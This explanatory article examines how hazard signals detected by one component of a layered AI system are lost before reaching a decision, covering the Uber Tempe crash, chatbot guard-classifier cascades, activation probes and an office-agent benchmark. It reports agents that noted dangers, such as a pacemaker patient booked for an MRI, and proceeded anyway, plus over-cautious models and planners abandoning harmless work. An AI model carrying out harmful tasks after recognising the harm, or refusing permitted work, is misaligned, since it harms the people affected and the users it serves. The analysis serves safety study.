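# How safety-relevant signals get discarded between perception and decision components in layered AI systems

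## What it means to register a hazard and then discard it

Many AI systems are chains of separate components that take in data, interpret it, in some cases forecast what happens next, choose a response and carry it out. An early component can detect a danger correctly while the system as a whole fails to respond adequately. In March 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving software killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, after tracking her for 5.6 seconds.

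Detecting a hazard and then discarding it is a different failure from never detecting it. A sharper camera or a larger training set helps a system that misses hazards, but does little for one that detects them and loses the signal before it reaches the brakes. That loss can be hard to notice because every component may pass its own tests. Systems are also designed to discard some signals, since a car that brakes for every doubtful radar return endangers the traffic behind it, and a chatbot that refuses at every suspicious word is of little use to a nurse asking about overdoses.

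### Four systems with the same shape

The chain is easiest to follow in a self-driving car. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) described each part of Uber's software in its report on the Tempe crash. Perception combined readings from lidar (which measures distance with laser light), radar and cameras. It tracked each object, calculated its heading and speed, and classified it as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other". Prediction then generated possible paths for the object from its past positions and a typical goal for its class. For example, a vehicle in a travel lane would normally continue in that lane. Planning compared those paths with the car's own route and changed the steering or speed if they crossed. The last layer was a human operator behind the wheel.

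A commercial chatbot often has a similar chain. A language model writes the answers, and separate models called guard classifiers score what users type, or what the language model writes, for signs of harm. A further rule has to turn the score into an action, such as blocking the answer or sending the conversation to a human reviewer. If the score is below a chosen threshold, the rule lets the text through.

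Inside the language model there is another chain, which nobody designed as one. The model passes each token (a word or piece of a word) through a stack of layers, and each layer hands the next a long list of numbers called activations. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, treats such a network as two systems joined at a chosen layer: an upstream system that turns the input into activations, and a downstream system that turns the activations into an output. A probe reads the numbers at the join. It is a small classifier that researchers train on labelled examples to predict some property of the input. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give its simplest form as

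ŷ = g(Wh + b)

where h is the list of activations, W and b are numbers fitted in training, and g converts the result into probabilities. If the training examples are harmful and harmless requests, ŷ estimates how likely a new request is to be harmful, before the model has written a word of its answer.

An agent is a language model that acts through a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and permissions, and sometimes other agents to work with. The model proposes a step, the scaffold executes it and returns the result, and the cycle repeats. *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) contains 600 office tasks of this kind. In one, the agent receives an email request to book a spa session for a client. The booking page lists a hot tub at 40 °C, and the client's record notes that she is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. One model both interprets this information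 and decides what to do, several screens apart, and the scaffold determines how much information carries over from one screen to the next.

### Registered, missed and discarded

Here, a hazard is a state of the world, or an intent behind a request, that calls for a protective response. It is registered once some component has represented it in a form that a later component could have used. If no component registers it, it is a missed hazard. A discarded signal is a hazard that was registered but got no adequate response because of something downstream of the detection. An adequate response can be modest, such as stopping to ask about the hot tub or booking a cooler one.

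A system registers a hazard when it recognises the danger in the case at hand; knowing in general that such actions are dangerous is not enough. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that a set of older language models recognised risky actions more than 98 per cent of the time when the actions were described in the abstract. When the same models read the full record of an agent taking such an action, they recognised the risk in 78 per cent of cases on average. In most of the remaining cases, the model missed the hazard, even if it could have said in general that, for example, deleting files without checking them is risky.

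Every hazard that gets no response belongs to one of two groups, which gives a simple identity (the bar means "given"):

P(no response | hazard) = P(not registered | hazard) + P(registered and no response | hazard)

The identity counts a lucky escape, as when a car happens to slow for a turn, as no response, because the system was not reacting to the hazard. The response rate after detection is the share of registered hazards that received an adequate response in time. Call it a, and let r be the share of hazards that the system registers. Then

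P(no response | hazard) = (1 − r) + r(1 − a) = 1 − ra

Suppose a system encounters 1,000 hazards, misses 50 and discards 100 of the 950 it registers. It responds to 850 of the 950 hazards it detects, about 89 per cent, and 150 hazards get no response. With a perfect detector, about 105 hazards would still get no response, because the decision stage, discarding at the same rate, would lose about 5 of the 50 newly registered hazards as well as the original 100.

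Measured values of the second term vary widely, even within one kind of system. *Unpredictable Safety* (2026) scored open-weight language models on whether they identified a harm and whether they gave guidance towards it anyway. The models did both in 4 per cent of the cases about human trafficking and 79 per cent of those about surveillance, so an average of the two rates would not accurately describe either category.

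In the SEAM tasks, models using step-by-step reasoning carried out between 18 and 51 per cent of the harmful tasks. Zhou and colleagues also showed the models the same pages outside the task and asked whether to proceed. The models answered "stop" for 81 to 89 per cent of the harms they had carried out. If those answers count as registering the hazards, the models registered most of them and then discarded them, so better detection would do little to prevent these failures.

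### Five ways to lose a signal

The simplest way for a system to discard a hazard signal is with a threshold, the score above which a component treats a detection as real or worth acting on. If a guard classifier rates a message at 0.6 and the blocking rule starts at 0.8, the rating has no effect.

A signal can clear every threshold and still be lost because the format one component uses to report to the next cannot represent it. Uber's prediction software assigned no goal to objects in the class "other" and treated them as stationary, so it could not represent an unidentified object crossing the road. The scaffold in SEAM returned the agent's earlier replies and actions to the model at each step but left out its earlier reasoning, so a worry that appeared only in the reasoning on the third screen was no longer available to the model on the fourth.

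Designers also suppress signals on purpose. Uber feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, so it added a feature called action suppression, which delayed its software's emergency braking by one second.

Other signals arrive intact but are overridden by a competing rule, a saving, or a person with the authority to decide otherwise. Li and Harris (2026), in *SafeDepth*, studied language models that skip some of their own layers to save computation. On one set of harmful requests, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave harmful answers 8 per cent of the time, while a layer-skipping version called FlexiDepth did so 42 per cent of the time. A probe could already identify harmful requests quite reliably halfway through the network, and FlexiDepth skips layers only in the upper half. In SEAM, the signal is overridden by the agent's assigned task. One agent wrote in its reasoning that an MRI scan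 was dangerous for a patient with a pacemaker and called this a potential safety issue, but still confirmed the booking.

Finally, a correct response can come too late, as when brakes engage a fifth of a second before impact, or when a reviewer opens a flagged conversation the next morning, after the user has acted on the answer. These losses can easily occur together, as they did in Tempe, where format, suppression and lateness all played a part.

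### Hard cases for the definition

A safety signal counts as discarded only if the hazard was real. If a smoke alarm sounds, the cook sees burnt toast, and nobody leaves the house, a signal was discarded if there was also a fire behind the wall, but not if there was no hazard. The cook's evidence and behavior could be identical in both cases, so the term doesn't imply blame. Whether it was reasonable to ignore the alarm is a separate question that depends on what the cook could tell at the time and how often that alarm is wrong.

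It is harder to judge whether a system registered a hazard when it tracked the object under the wrong label. Uber's software classed the pedestrian at various moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and "other", and never as a pedestrian. The planner could have braked without the correct label if it had a forecast that something solid would be in the car's lane, so the wrong label alone does not make this a missed hazard. Perception had a series of her positions from which to make that forecast, but the software dropped the series each time the label changed, and it forecast a collision only 1.2 seconds before impact. The system therefore registered an object 5.6 seconds before impact but registered the collision course much later, after discarding data that could have supported an earlier forecast.

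Information that a probe can read in a network's activations is the hardest to interpret because, as *Probing Classifiers* (2021) noted, finding a property there doesn't show that the model uses it to make predictions. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found evidence of this gap in image models that count objects. In the final layer, a probe could accurately read the count from the parts of the network that correspond to the objects, but swapping those activations for others no longer affected the model's answer. In the middle layers, the swap changed the answer, although a probe could recover little of the count there.

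Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, analysed a probe that reads truth and falsehood in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, using a tool that splits activations into thousands of separate features. Of the 100 features most aligned with the probe, only 12 were also among the 100 to which the model's true-or-false output was most sensitive, though chance would give fewer than one. Removing features from this shared group flipped the model's answer in up to 27 per cent of cases, compared with 6 per cent for features that ranked high for the probe alone and 1 per cent for random ones.

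Harding sets out three criteria for saying that activations represent a property: they carry information about it, the system uses that information to perform its task, and they could in principle misrepresent it. These criteria are relative to a task, so a model can register a hazard in one task and discard it in another. For example, it may use information about harm when someone asks whether a request is harmful, but fail to use it when the same request arrives as an order. If the criteria were not relative to a task, the second would make a discarded signal close to a contradiction, because discarding a signal means not using it. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that tying representation to particular tasks makes such claims less general and so less explanatory, and it also drops the third criterion. That may be right for a theory of representation, but the task-relative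 version is more useful for tracing a lost signal, because what matters there is whether information reached one particular decision.

The words "could have used" require an actual later component. If engineers have wired a probe to a filter, the probe's alarm is a registered hazard even if the model's own layers don't use the information. Barez and colleagues defend probes as detectors on similar grounds. Their example is a simple probe that separated triggered from ordinary inputs almost perfectly in models trained to misbehave at a hidden trigger, which is enough to flag danger even if it doesn't explain the mechanism. Where nobody has attached a probe, readable information is only a candidate for a registered hazard. Researchers then have to intervene, for instance by deleting the information from the activations and checking whether the model behaves differently. A null result doesn't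 settle the question, because the network may carry the same information by another route.

### The charge that the system knew and did nothing

People who say after an accident that "the system knew and did nothing" are relying on four premises:

1. Some component registered the hazard.
2. A later part of the system discarded it.
3. Passing it on would have prevented the harm.
4. Treating all similar signals that way would not have cost more than it saved.

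Hindsight is the main threat to judging whether a system registered a hazard. In *Hindsight bias*, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff acknowledges the influence of Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 study of Pearl Harbor. After the attack, people blamed the American naval commander for missing signals that had been buried in noise. Someone reading a crash log can make the same mistake, because they know which of ten thousand entries mattered, and that entry now looks obvious. The psychological finding is less settled than its fame suggests. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public atlas of replications, lists three attempts to repeat Fischhoff's 1975 work, of which one succeeded and two failed. But the problem remains whether or not the finding holds, because an entry that looked like thousands of harmless ones did not single out this hazard. Fischhoff also distinguishes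 the bias from what people can legitimately learn after the event, and auditors can preserve that distinction by defining what counts as registration before they open the log.

A further problem with language models is that asking about a hazard may cause the model to recognise it. Models running without step-by-step reasoning answered "stop" for 62 to 73 per cent of SEAM's harmful tasks when asked. But in 99 per cent of the harmful runs of one such model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the agent's text never mentioned the decisive fact before the booking went through, so it is doubtful that the model had registered a hazard it could then discard.

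The second premise requires identifying what discarded the signal, but there may be no single cause. Li and Harris tested for one by skipping or restoring one later layer at a time. In six cases skipping a layer turned a refusal into a harmful answer, in one case restoring a layer turned a harmful answer into a refusal, and 170 refusals did not change. A single layer can therefore determine the outcome, but usually does not. When people and machines are both involved, deciding which of them discarded the signal is partly a decision about who is responsible. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* gives the probable cause of the Tempe crash as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system, with Uber's safety management as a contributing factor. The software did not alert the operator when it began to withhold braking.

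Supporting the third premise requires knowing what would have happened otherwise, and the evidence for that is often weaker than it looks. During its tests, Uber disengaged the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car. Volvo simulated how that braking would have handled 20 versions of the pedestrian's walk, and it avoided a collision in 17 of them. The simulation assumed ideal sensors and replaced both Uber's detection and its decision rule with Volvo's, so it cannot show what Uber's software would have achieved by acting on its own detections. Zhou and colleagues ran a cleaner test. They replayed an agent's run up to the final confirmation page and split it into two branches, on one of which they first asked the agent whether the action should go ahead. The question lowered harmful confirmations by 5 percentage points without step-by-step reasoning and by 12 with it, but most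 of them still happened. By that page, facts from earlier screens had mostly stopped affecting the agent's judgement.

False alarms count against the fourth premise. Each harmful SEAM task has a harmless twin that differs in one fact, such as the temperature of a tub, which is 32 °C in the harmless version. Claude Opus 5 without step-by-step reasoning carried out fewer than 1 per cent of the harmful tasks, but it finished only 66 per cent of the harmless ones, while most of the less cautious models finished over 90 per cent. A milder measure, adding one sentence that told the agent to check the screen for anything unsafe, had less effect on harmless work. It cut harmful actions by DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 78 to 56 per cent and lowered its completion of harmless tasks by about 5 points.

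That trade-off looks good in a benchmark with one harmless task for every harmful one. But if one real booking in a thousand were harmful, the sentence would prevent about one harm in every 4,500 bookings and leave around 240 harmless ones undone. That may well be acceptable when the hazard is a hot tub booked for a pregnant client, since somebody can finish an abandoned booking by hand. It is much less clear that a car should brake hard in traffic 240 times to avoid one collision.

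## How thresholds and hand-offs lose information, and why they exist

The trade-off between harms prevented and bookings abandoned recurs wherever one component controls how much of its evidence reaches the next. Perception software, for example, reduces a cloud of lidar points to a short list of objects. Any such step can lose a hazard, but most exist for good reasons. Engineers worked out much of the relevant mathematics in the 1980s for networks of military sensors, and it applies equally to a chain of software components.

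### What a later stage cannot recover

The basic limit is a theorem called the data processing inequality. Let y be the fact that matters, such as whether a pedestrian is about to cross, x the sensor data, and z whatever perception passes on to the planner. If perception computes z from x alone, the three form a chain y → x → z, and

I(y; z) ≤ I(y; x)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. However cleverly the planner analyses z, it cannot get back anything about the pedestrian that perception left out. The two sides are equal only if z keeps everything in x that bears on y, so a component can compress its data heavily and lose nothing, provided it throws away only what is irrelevant to the hazard. Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, prove a matching result for decisions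 between two classes: the best possible classifier working from z makes at least as many errors as the best possible classifier working from x.

The theorem covers one message about one batch of data. A planner that receives new data, such as the next camera frame or a second sensor's output, may still detect the hazard, though perhaps too late to act on it.

It also describes an observer with unlimited computing power, which real components don't have. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) define a measure of the information that a limited observer can use. Unlike ordinary mutual information, this measure can increase through computation. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) gives an example with cellular automata, grids of cells that follow a simple fixed rule. Running the rule greatly increases the information content of the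 input for an observer with limited time, although nothing is added from outside.

Turgeman and Tirer study a classifier that learns the average member of each of two classes from examples, and that would become the best possible classifier with unlimited examples. They prove that for any finite number of examples, some way of processing the data beforehand lowers its error rate. The processing they construct keeps the direction in which the two classes differ and removes noise in other directions. A planner may likewise drive better from a list of objects than from raw lidar points, even though the list contains less information. Sending everything downstream is therefore not a general remedy for discarded signals, and the outcome depends on which details the hand-off keeps.

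### Why a verdict carries less than a score

Suppose a detector has to choose between H₁, a hazard is present, and H₀, there is none. The likelihood ratio

Λ(x) = P(x | H₁) / P(x | H₀)

measures how much more probable the data x would be with a hazard than without one. According to the Neyman-Pearson lemma, which the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933, the best test raises the alarm when Λ exceeds a threshold. No other test with the same false-alarm rate catches more hazards. So there is nothing wrong with a threshold as such. The trouble starts when a component applies one to its own share of the evidence and passes on only the result.

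Two independent detectors might watch the same stretch of road for a controller that should brake when the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio for a hazard exceeds 2.0. Each detector applies that threshold itself and reports only yes or no. If both score 1.5, each reading is about 4.5 times as probable with a hazard as without, but both detectors report "no" and the car doesn't brake. A controller that received the scores could add them, because the log likelihood ratios of independent readings sum. The total of 3.0 means that the two readings together are about 20 times as probable with a hazard as without, so the controller would brake.

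The verdicts mislead the controller as well as omitting information. A detector with this threshold might, for example, catch 85 per cent of hazards and raise a false alarm in 1.2 per cent of harmless cases. For a controller that knows these rates, each "no" has a log-likelihood ratio of ln(0.15/0.988), or −1.9, and two add up to −3.8. The readings favoured a hazard by 20 to 1, but the controller correctly infers that the verdicts favour safety by about 43 to 1.

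The answer in this example depends on the detectors being independent. If the second detector were a copy of the first, its 1.5 would add nothing and "no" would be the right answer. When readings depend on each other, as they might for two cameras facing the same low sun, simple thresholds on each detector's likelihood ratio are generally no longer optimal. *Distributed Detection With Multiple Sensors* (Viswanathan and Varshney, 1997) describes the general problem as intractable.

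Even when detectors are independent, their thresholds have to be chosen together. *Detection with Distributed Sensors* (Tenney and Sandell, 1981) extended classical detection theory to this setting by treating the detectors as a team. In one of its examples, the penalty for two detectors is 0 if both are right, 1 if one is wrong, and more than 2 if both are wrong. Because a double error is worse than two single ones, the best threshold for each detector depends on how often the other is wrong.

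*Decentralized Detection*, a survey by Tsitsiklis, gives the general result. If the readings are independent given the truth, each detector should still compare its likelihood ratio with thresholds, but the best thresholds depend on what every other detector and the final decision-maker do. The message that is best for the system can therefore be a very poor verdict on its own. In the road example, both detectors could report "yes" at 1.0, with the controller braking only if both did. Each detector would raise more false alarms than before, but a pair of readings at 1.5 would stop the car. Component tests encourage a team to tune its detector to be right by itself, and that tuning may be bad for the system.

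Thomopoulos, Viswanathan and Bougoulias (1987), in *Optimal Decision Fusion in Multiple Sensor Systems*, put numbers on the loss. They began with two identical detectors, each fixed at a false-alarm rate p and a detection rate q, that share only verdicts. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at p, the controller has to raise the alarm when both say yes and toss a coin when they disagree, which gives

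p² + ½ · 2p(1 − p) = p

The same calculation for real hazards gives exactly q, so the second detector adds nothing. With three or more detectors, combining verdicts does help. Thomopoulos and colleagues then compared three kinds of message from four detectors, each with a detection rate of 95 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. With verdicts alone, the system caught 99.95 per cent of hazards and had a false-alarm rate of 1.4 per cent. In the second case, each detector added one bit marking whether its reading was close to the threshold, which the two detectors at 1.5 did not report. Detection rose to 99.98 per cent and false alarms fell to 0.13 per cent. Sending the raw data gave the same detection rate and a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. The extra bit from each detector therefore recovered nearly all of the loss, at least for the normally distributed readings in this example.

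Long chains of detectors do worse than detectors working in parallel. Tsitsiklis notes that with only two detectors, however, a chain is at least as good as a parallel design whose controller has no readings of its own, because the second detector can combine the first one's verdict with its own full reading. But as more detectors are added, the probability of error falls exponentially in a parallel design, while in a chain that passes on one bit at a time it never falls below some fixed level, unless a single reading can provide arbitrarily strong evidence. One bit cannot show how strong the evidence behind it is, so the next detector must either give a weak verdict too much weight or overturn a strong one too easily.

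### A cascade of a million items

Each detector in those chains still examines the case itself. In a cascade, however, an item that one stage drops never reaches the next. Chatbot operators, among others, build their filters this way. Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 items, of which 100 are harmful. A fast first classifier catches 99 per cent of the harmful items and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. A slower second classifier examines the flagged items and keeps 90 per cent of the harmful ones and 1 per cent of the harmless ones. Human reviewers have time to read 200 of the remaining items, which they pick at random.

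| Point in the cascade | Harmful items | Harmless items | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| After the first classifier | 99 | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| After the second classifier | 89 | 500 | 15% |
| Read by reviewers | 30 | 170 | 15% |

The service could truthfully report a detection rate of 99 per cent, yet its reviewers see only about 30 of the 100 harmful items. The first classifier misses one, the second discards about 10, and about 59 sit unread in the queue. If the reviewers act correctly on every item they see, the service responds to about 30 of the 99 it detected, or about 31 per cent. A perfect first classifier would add less than one item to the 30.

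The second classifier discards 10 real cases, a tenth of the harmful items that reach it, but reviewers see about 75 times as many harmful items with it as they would without it. If it were removed, they would draw their 200 items from a pile of 50,094 and find 0.4 harmful ones on average.

A stricter second classifier would do better still. If its scores are normally distributed and the operator raises the threshold until only 0.1 per cent of harmless items pass, it would keep about 70 per cent of the harmful ones. Reviewers can then read all 119 remaining items, and they find 69 harmful ones. The stage now discards three times as many harmful items as before, but the system responds to more than twice as many. The looser threshold looked more cautious, but it moved the loss into the queue, where chance decided which items got attention.

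The operator could also pass on the second classifier's scores instead of a bare "keep", and have the reviewers read the 200 highest-scoring items. On the same assumptions, they would find about 78. The best threshold for this stage therefore depends on how many reviewers are on shift that day, which the classifier's developers may never have known. To produce this table for a real service, someone would have to sample the items each stage discarded, because those items leave no other trace.

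### The case for discarding signals

The main reason to discard signals is that most hazards safety systems look for are rare. The first classifier in the cascade is good by most standards, but only about one in 500 of the items it flags is harmful. If a system acted on every alarm, nearly all its actions would be responses to false alarms.

False alarms can also make people less responsive to real ones. Someone who has checked 500 alarms and found one real problem will probably check the next one less carefully, or switch the alarm off. In an invented example, a sensitive setting detects 99 per cent of hazards but is wrong so often that operators respond to only 60 per cent of its real alarms. A stricter setting detects 90 per cent of hazards, and operators respond to 90 per cent of its real alarms. Operators would then act on about 59 hazards in 100 with the sensitive setting and 81 with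 the stricter one. The size of the effect will differ between workplaces, but discarding weak signals can make operators more likely to act on the strong ones.

In a car, the false response can itself be dangerous, as Uber feared when it added action suppression. In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) studied excessive caution as a security problem. They asked whether an attacker could make a self-driving car stop, or give up a necessary lane change, by placing ordinary objects where they should not affect its driving. Their testing tool automatically varied the surroundings within limits chosen so that a reasonable planner would carry on, and they counted any planner that gave up its manoeuvre as over-cautious.

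Wan and colleagues tested three planners from two open-source driving systems, Apollo and Autoware, and found nine flaws. Seven could make the car stop permanently, one could otherwise keep it from reaching its destination, and one could cause an emergency stop. They traced eight of the flaws to over-cautious safety margins or guesses about what others on the road intended, and the ninth to a likely programming error. A general-purpose testing tool found none of the flaws in 24 hours, so routine tests could easily miss such over-caution. In a short companion paper, *Demo*, Wan, Shen and colleagues showed a needless stop in a simulator that ended in a rear-end collision.

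The same behaviour can occur without an attacker. Wan and colleagues describe a video of a Waymo robotaxi that got stuck for more than ten minutes at traffic cones that were not blocking the road. The car's display showed the surroundings correctly, which suggests the fault was in the planner. The car called remote operators twice, but their help made matters worse, and a crew eventually had to drive out to it. A stranded car can push other traffic into the oncoming lane.

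The study shows that too much caution can also be unsafe. It cannot show that over-caution causes more harm than discarded signals do, because it covers open-source software from around 2022 and does not report how often such stops happen on real roads. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the eight flaws are hard to fix, since smaller margins could cause the collisions the margins are meant to prevent. They suggest varying the margin with the car's speed, but leave the design of such a rule to future work.

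### Filtering objects by their relevance to driving

A planner might avoid some of this trade-off if it discarded objects based on how much they mattered as well as how certain the detector was. Ceccarelli and Montecchi tested this idea on recorded drives in *Better and safer autonomous driving with predicted object relevance*. An object detector typically proposes many boxes around possible objects, each with a confidence between 0 and 1, and the system normally drops every box below a fixed confidence. Ceccarelli and Montecchi gave each box a second number, its criticality, which is higher if the object is close to the car, is on a collision course or would soon reach the collision point.

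They ran six detectors on ten 20-second scenes from nuScenes, a public collection of drives in Boston and Singapore, and fed the boxes that passed a confidence threshold to a trajectory planner. Their score measures how far the resulting plan departs from the one the planner makes when it knows every object's true position, with zero being a perfect match. They used the threshold that gave each detector its best score as the baseline.

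Among the baselines, a lidar-based detector called REG had an average precision, the usual measure of detection accuracy, of 0.45, against 0.32 for a camera-based one called FCOS3D. Yet REG led to much worse plans, with a mean planning score of 78.95 against FCOS3D's 4.10 (lower is better), possibly because the planner also relies on each object's size, orientation and speed, which average precision does not capture.

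Next, Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2024), in *Object criticality for safer navigation*, dropped boxes of low criticality, even if the detector was confident about them. REG's mean score improved from 78.95 to 43.80, while FCOS3D's barely moved, from 4.10 to 4.08. Across the six detectors the averages mostly improved, but in some cases the worst single moment got worse because the filter had removed too much in a difficult scene. This pattern is worrying for safety because accidents happen in the worst moments, which an average can hide.

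The opposite policy was to keep every highly critical box, however low its confidence. This made REG's plans worse on average, raising its mean score from 78.95 to 81.36 and its median from 22.75 to 27.33 (lower is better). Many of the boxes it kept were false detections close to the car, and the planner swerved or slowed for them. But in one scene the policy also kept a real bus. REG had detected the bus with a confidence below the threshold of 0.55, so the ordinary filter had deleted it and the planner had plotted its path as if the road were clear. With the bus restored, at slightly the wrong size and angle, the path moved closer to the correct one.

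A compromise did better than either policy. It multiplied the confidence threshold by a fixed factor for objects of low criticality and divided it by the same factor for critical ones. With a base threshold of 0.65 and a factor of 1.3, an object of low criticality needs a confidence of about 0.85 and a critical one only 0.5. This rule improved the score in 28 of 36 comparisons with dropping objects of low criticality. For one detector, SSN, the value at the worst moment fell from 118.75 under the baseline to 69.92.

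These gains are probably somewhat inflated, because Ceccarelli and Montecchi searched many combinations of settings and reported the best ones on the same ten scenes. They also acknowledge that the score does not measure safety. It counts both a harmless detour and a path through a bus as departures from the ideal plan, without distinguishing which would hurt someone. Their results support the idea that a threshold should depend on what is at stake, but don't establish how many collisions such a threshold would prevent.

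### When a threshold is worth its losses

What is at stake can go into the threshold directly. Let p be the probability that a hazard is real, given all the evidence available when the system decides. Let B be the harm that a response would avert if the hazard is real, and C the cost of responding if it is not. Discarding the signal has the lower expected cost when

pB < (1 − p)C

or, put another way, when p is below C/(B + C). In terms of the likelihood ratio, the system should respond when

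Λ > [P(H₀) / P(H₁)] × (C / B)

The right-hand side contains only the base rate and the costs, so the detector's accuracy alone doesn't determine the correct threshold. The threshold of 2.0 in the two-detector example corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 7.4. If a hazard is present in one case in 100, 2.0 is correct when failing to respond to a real hazard is about 13 times as bad as a false alarm. If it is 100 times as bad, the threshold should be close to zero, and either detector's 1.5 would have exceeded it on its own.

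In the cascade, the first classifier flags about 505 harmless items for every harmful one. Automatically blocking everything it flags would make sense only if stopping one harmful item were worth more than 505 wrongful blocks. Among items still flagged after the second classifier, the ratio is 5.6 to one, so automatic blocking would be justified for many more kinds of harm.

A component in the middle of a chain faces a cheaper choice, because it only has to decide whether the next stage should look. Let q be the probability that later stages would respond properly to a real hazard if they received it, and D the cost of having them handle one more item. Leaving aside any false responses that those stages might make, discarding pays only if

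pqB < D

For two detectors in the same car, D is the burden of sending a number instead of a "no". This is close to zero, so almost no threshold between them would pass this test. For human reviewers with a full queue, D is high because every item they read takes the place of another that may be harmful, so a strict threshold can be the safer choice.

Since C also depends on the response, a system with only one drastic response must ignore signals that would justify a milder one. Suppose a needless hard stop does a hundredth of the harm that a hard stop would avert in a real emergency. The car should then brake hard once the probability of a hazard exceeds about 1 per cent. If easing off the accelerator averts half as much harm but does only a hundredth as much harm when there is no hazard, it is worth doing from about 0.02 per cent.

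## The Tempe crash: a pedestrian tracked for 5.6 seconds

Moderate braking would probably have prevented the Tempe crash if it had started early enough. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Uber's test car hit Elaine Herzberg, 49, at 39 mph as she pushed a bicycle across a road with a 45 mph limit, away from any crosswalk. The car recorded what its sensors detected, how the software labelled each object and where it predicted the object would go, so NTSB investigators could trace where the warning was lost. The software reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. Most of the losses of information came from rules Uber had written deliberately.

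### The last 5.6 seconds

Herzberg was walking from the car's left to its right. She had left the median and was crossing two left-turn lanes when the car's radar first detected her, about 350 feet (107 m) ahead. One more lane separated those lanes from the car's. The timeline below comes from the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, with more exact speeds from the final accident report.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Forecast |
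|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Alternating between the two |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
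| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The car slowed slightly towards the end for a right turn at the next intersection, not in response to Herzberg.

With 1.5 seconds left before impact, the software classified her as a stationary object at the edge of the lane and planned to steer around her on the right, the side she was walking towards. By 1.2 seconds that plan no longer worked, and the software correctly detected an emergency. It did so from her current position, without having forecast that she would cross. It had just reclassified her as a bicycle and apparently predicted that the bicycle would travel along the car's own lane.

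The software held back its emergency braking for the next second. It then sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The slowdown may not have started by the time the operator grabbed the wheel, 0.02 seconds before impact.

Early press accounts were simpler than the final report. Streetsblog California (2018) quoted the NTSB's preliminary findings, in which Uber said that emergency braking was not enabled while the computer was driving. It also repeated a claim from anonymous Uber sources that the company had made the system less sensitive to unidentified objects. According to the final report, the computer could brake hard in some emergencies, after a delay, but not in this one. A blog post, *Early leaks and reports on Uber weren't too long on the truth*, objects to the popular version in which the software dismissed Herzberg as a false positive. The timeline supports that objection,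 since the software tracked her until the crash and kept forecasting the wrong path.

### Why the software never forecast a crossing

Each time the software changed Herzberg's label, it discarded her earlier positions. Radar had estimated her speed 5.6 seconds before impact, but when lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later, the software labeled her "other" and treated her as a new object with no history and no known speed. Between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds before impact, the label changed several times, and each change reset the forecast to "stationary".

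Dropping the history can't be the whole explanation, because the software kept the label "bicycle" from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact, long enough to build up a new history. Judging by the lane widths, Herzberg was walking at roughly 1.6 m/s, so she moved well over a metre sideways in that time. The software still predicted that she would travel along the next lane, because it typically assumed that a bicycle in a traffic lane would follow that lane.

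The same goal applied to vehicles, and an "other" had no goal. The software did not consider an "other" a possible obstacle unless it was directly in the car's path. Of the four labels, only "pedestrian" could have produced the right forecast, and even that label would have helped only in part, since pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no explicit goal either. To forecast that such a person would cross, the software had to rely on their observed movement, and it had to keep classifying them as a pedestrian because relabelling erased that history.

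Uber had good reason to expect people to cross there. Its fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered jaywalkers. Uber used motorised dummies to train operators for this hazard, but its software could not assign jaywalkers the goal of crossing the road.

Researchers disagree about which component to blame. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) faults perception, which detected Herzberg with several sensors but could not settle on one class for her. In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues fault decision-making that could not cope with realistic perception errors, although they add that neither component is adequate or inadequate by itself. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) places the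 failure between perception and decision-making, calling it a "Perceive—Act breakdown" made worse by weak oversight.

Piazzoni and colleagues have the stronger argument, at least for Tempe. Labels will change from frame to frame when a sensor picks up a person and a bicycle together at night, and it is much harder to build a classifier that avoids this than a planner that tolerates it. They propose testing planners for this tolerance. In Apollo, the open-source driving system, they bypassed perception and gave the planner a list of the true objects in a simulated scene, then randomly deleted objects from the list for some frames. This let them study effects that average accuracy scores can hide, such as what happens when one object is lost for a long stretch.

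Apollo has shown a similar weakness when running with its own perception. In a simulated collision described in *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024), Apollo detected a pedestrian and planned around them, then lost the detection for a few frames and made a new plan as if nobody were there. It detected the pedestrian again too late to stop. In the same tests, Apollo also stopped for an obstacle that did not exist. Keeping every lost object in the planner's memory for longer would probably cause more stops of that kind.

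### Rules that held back the brakes

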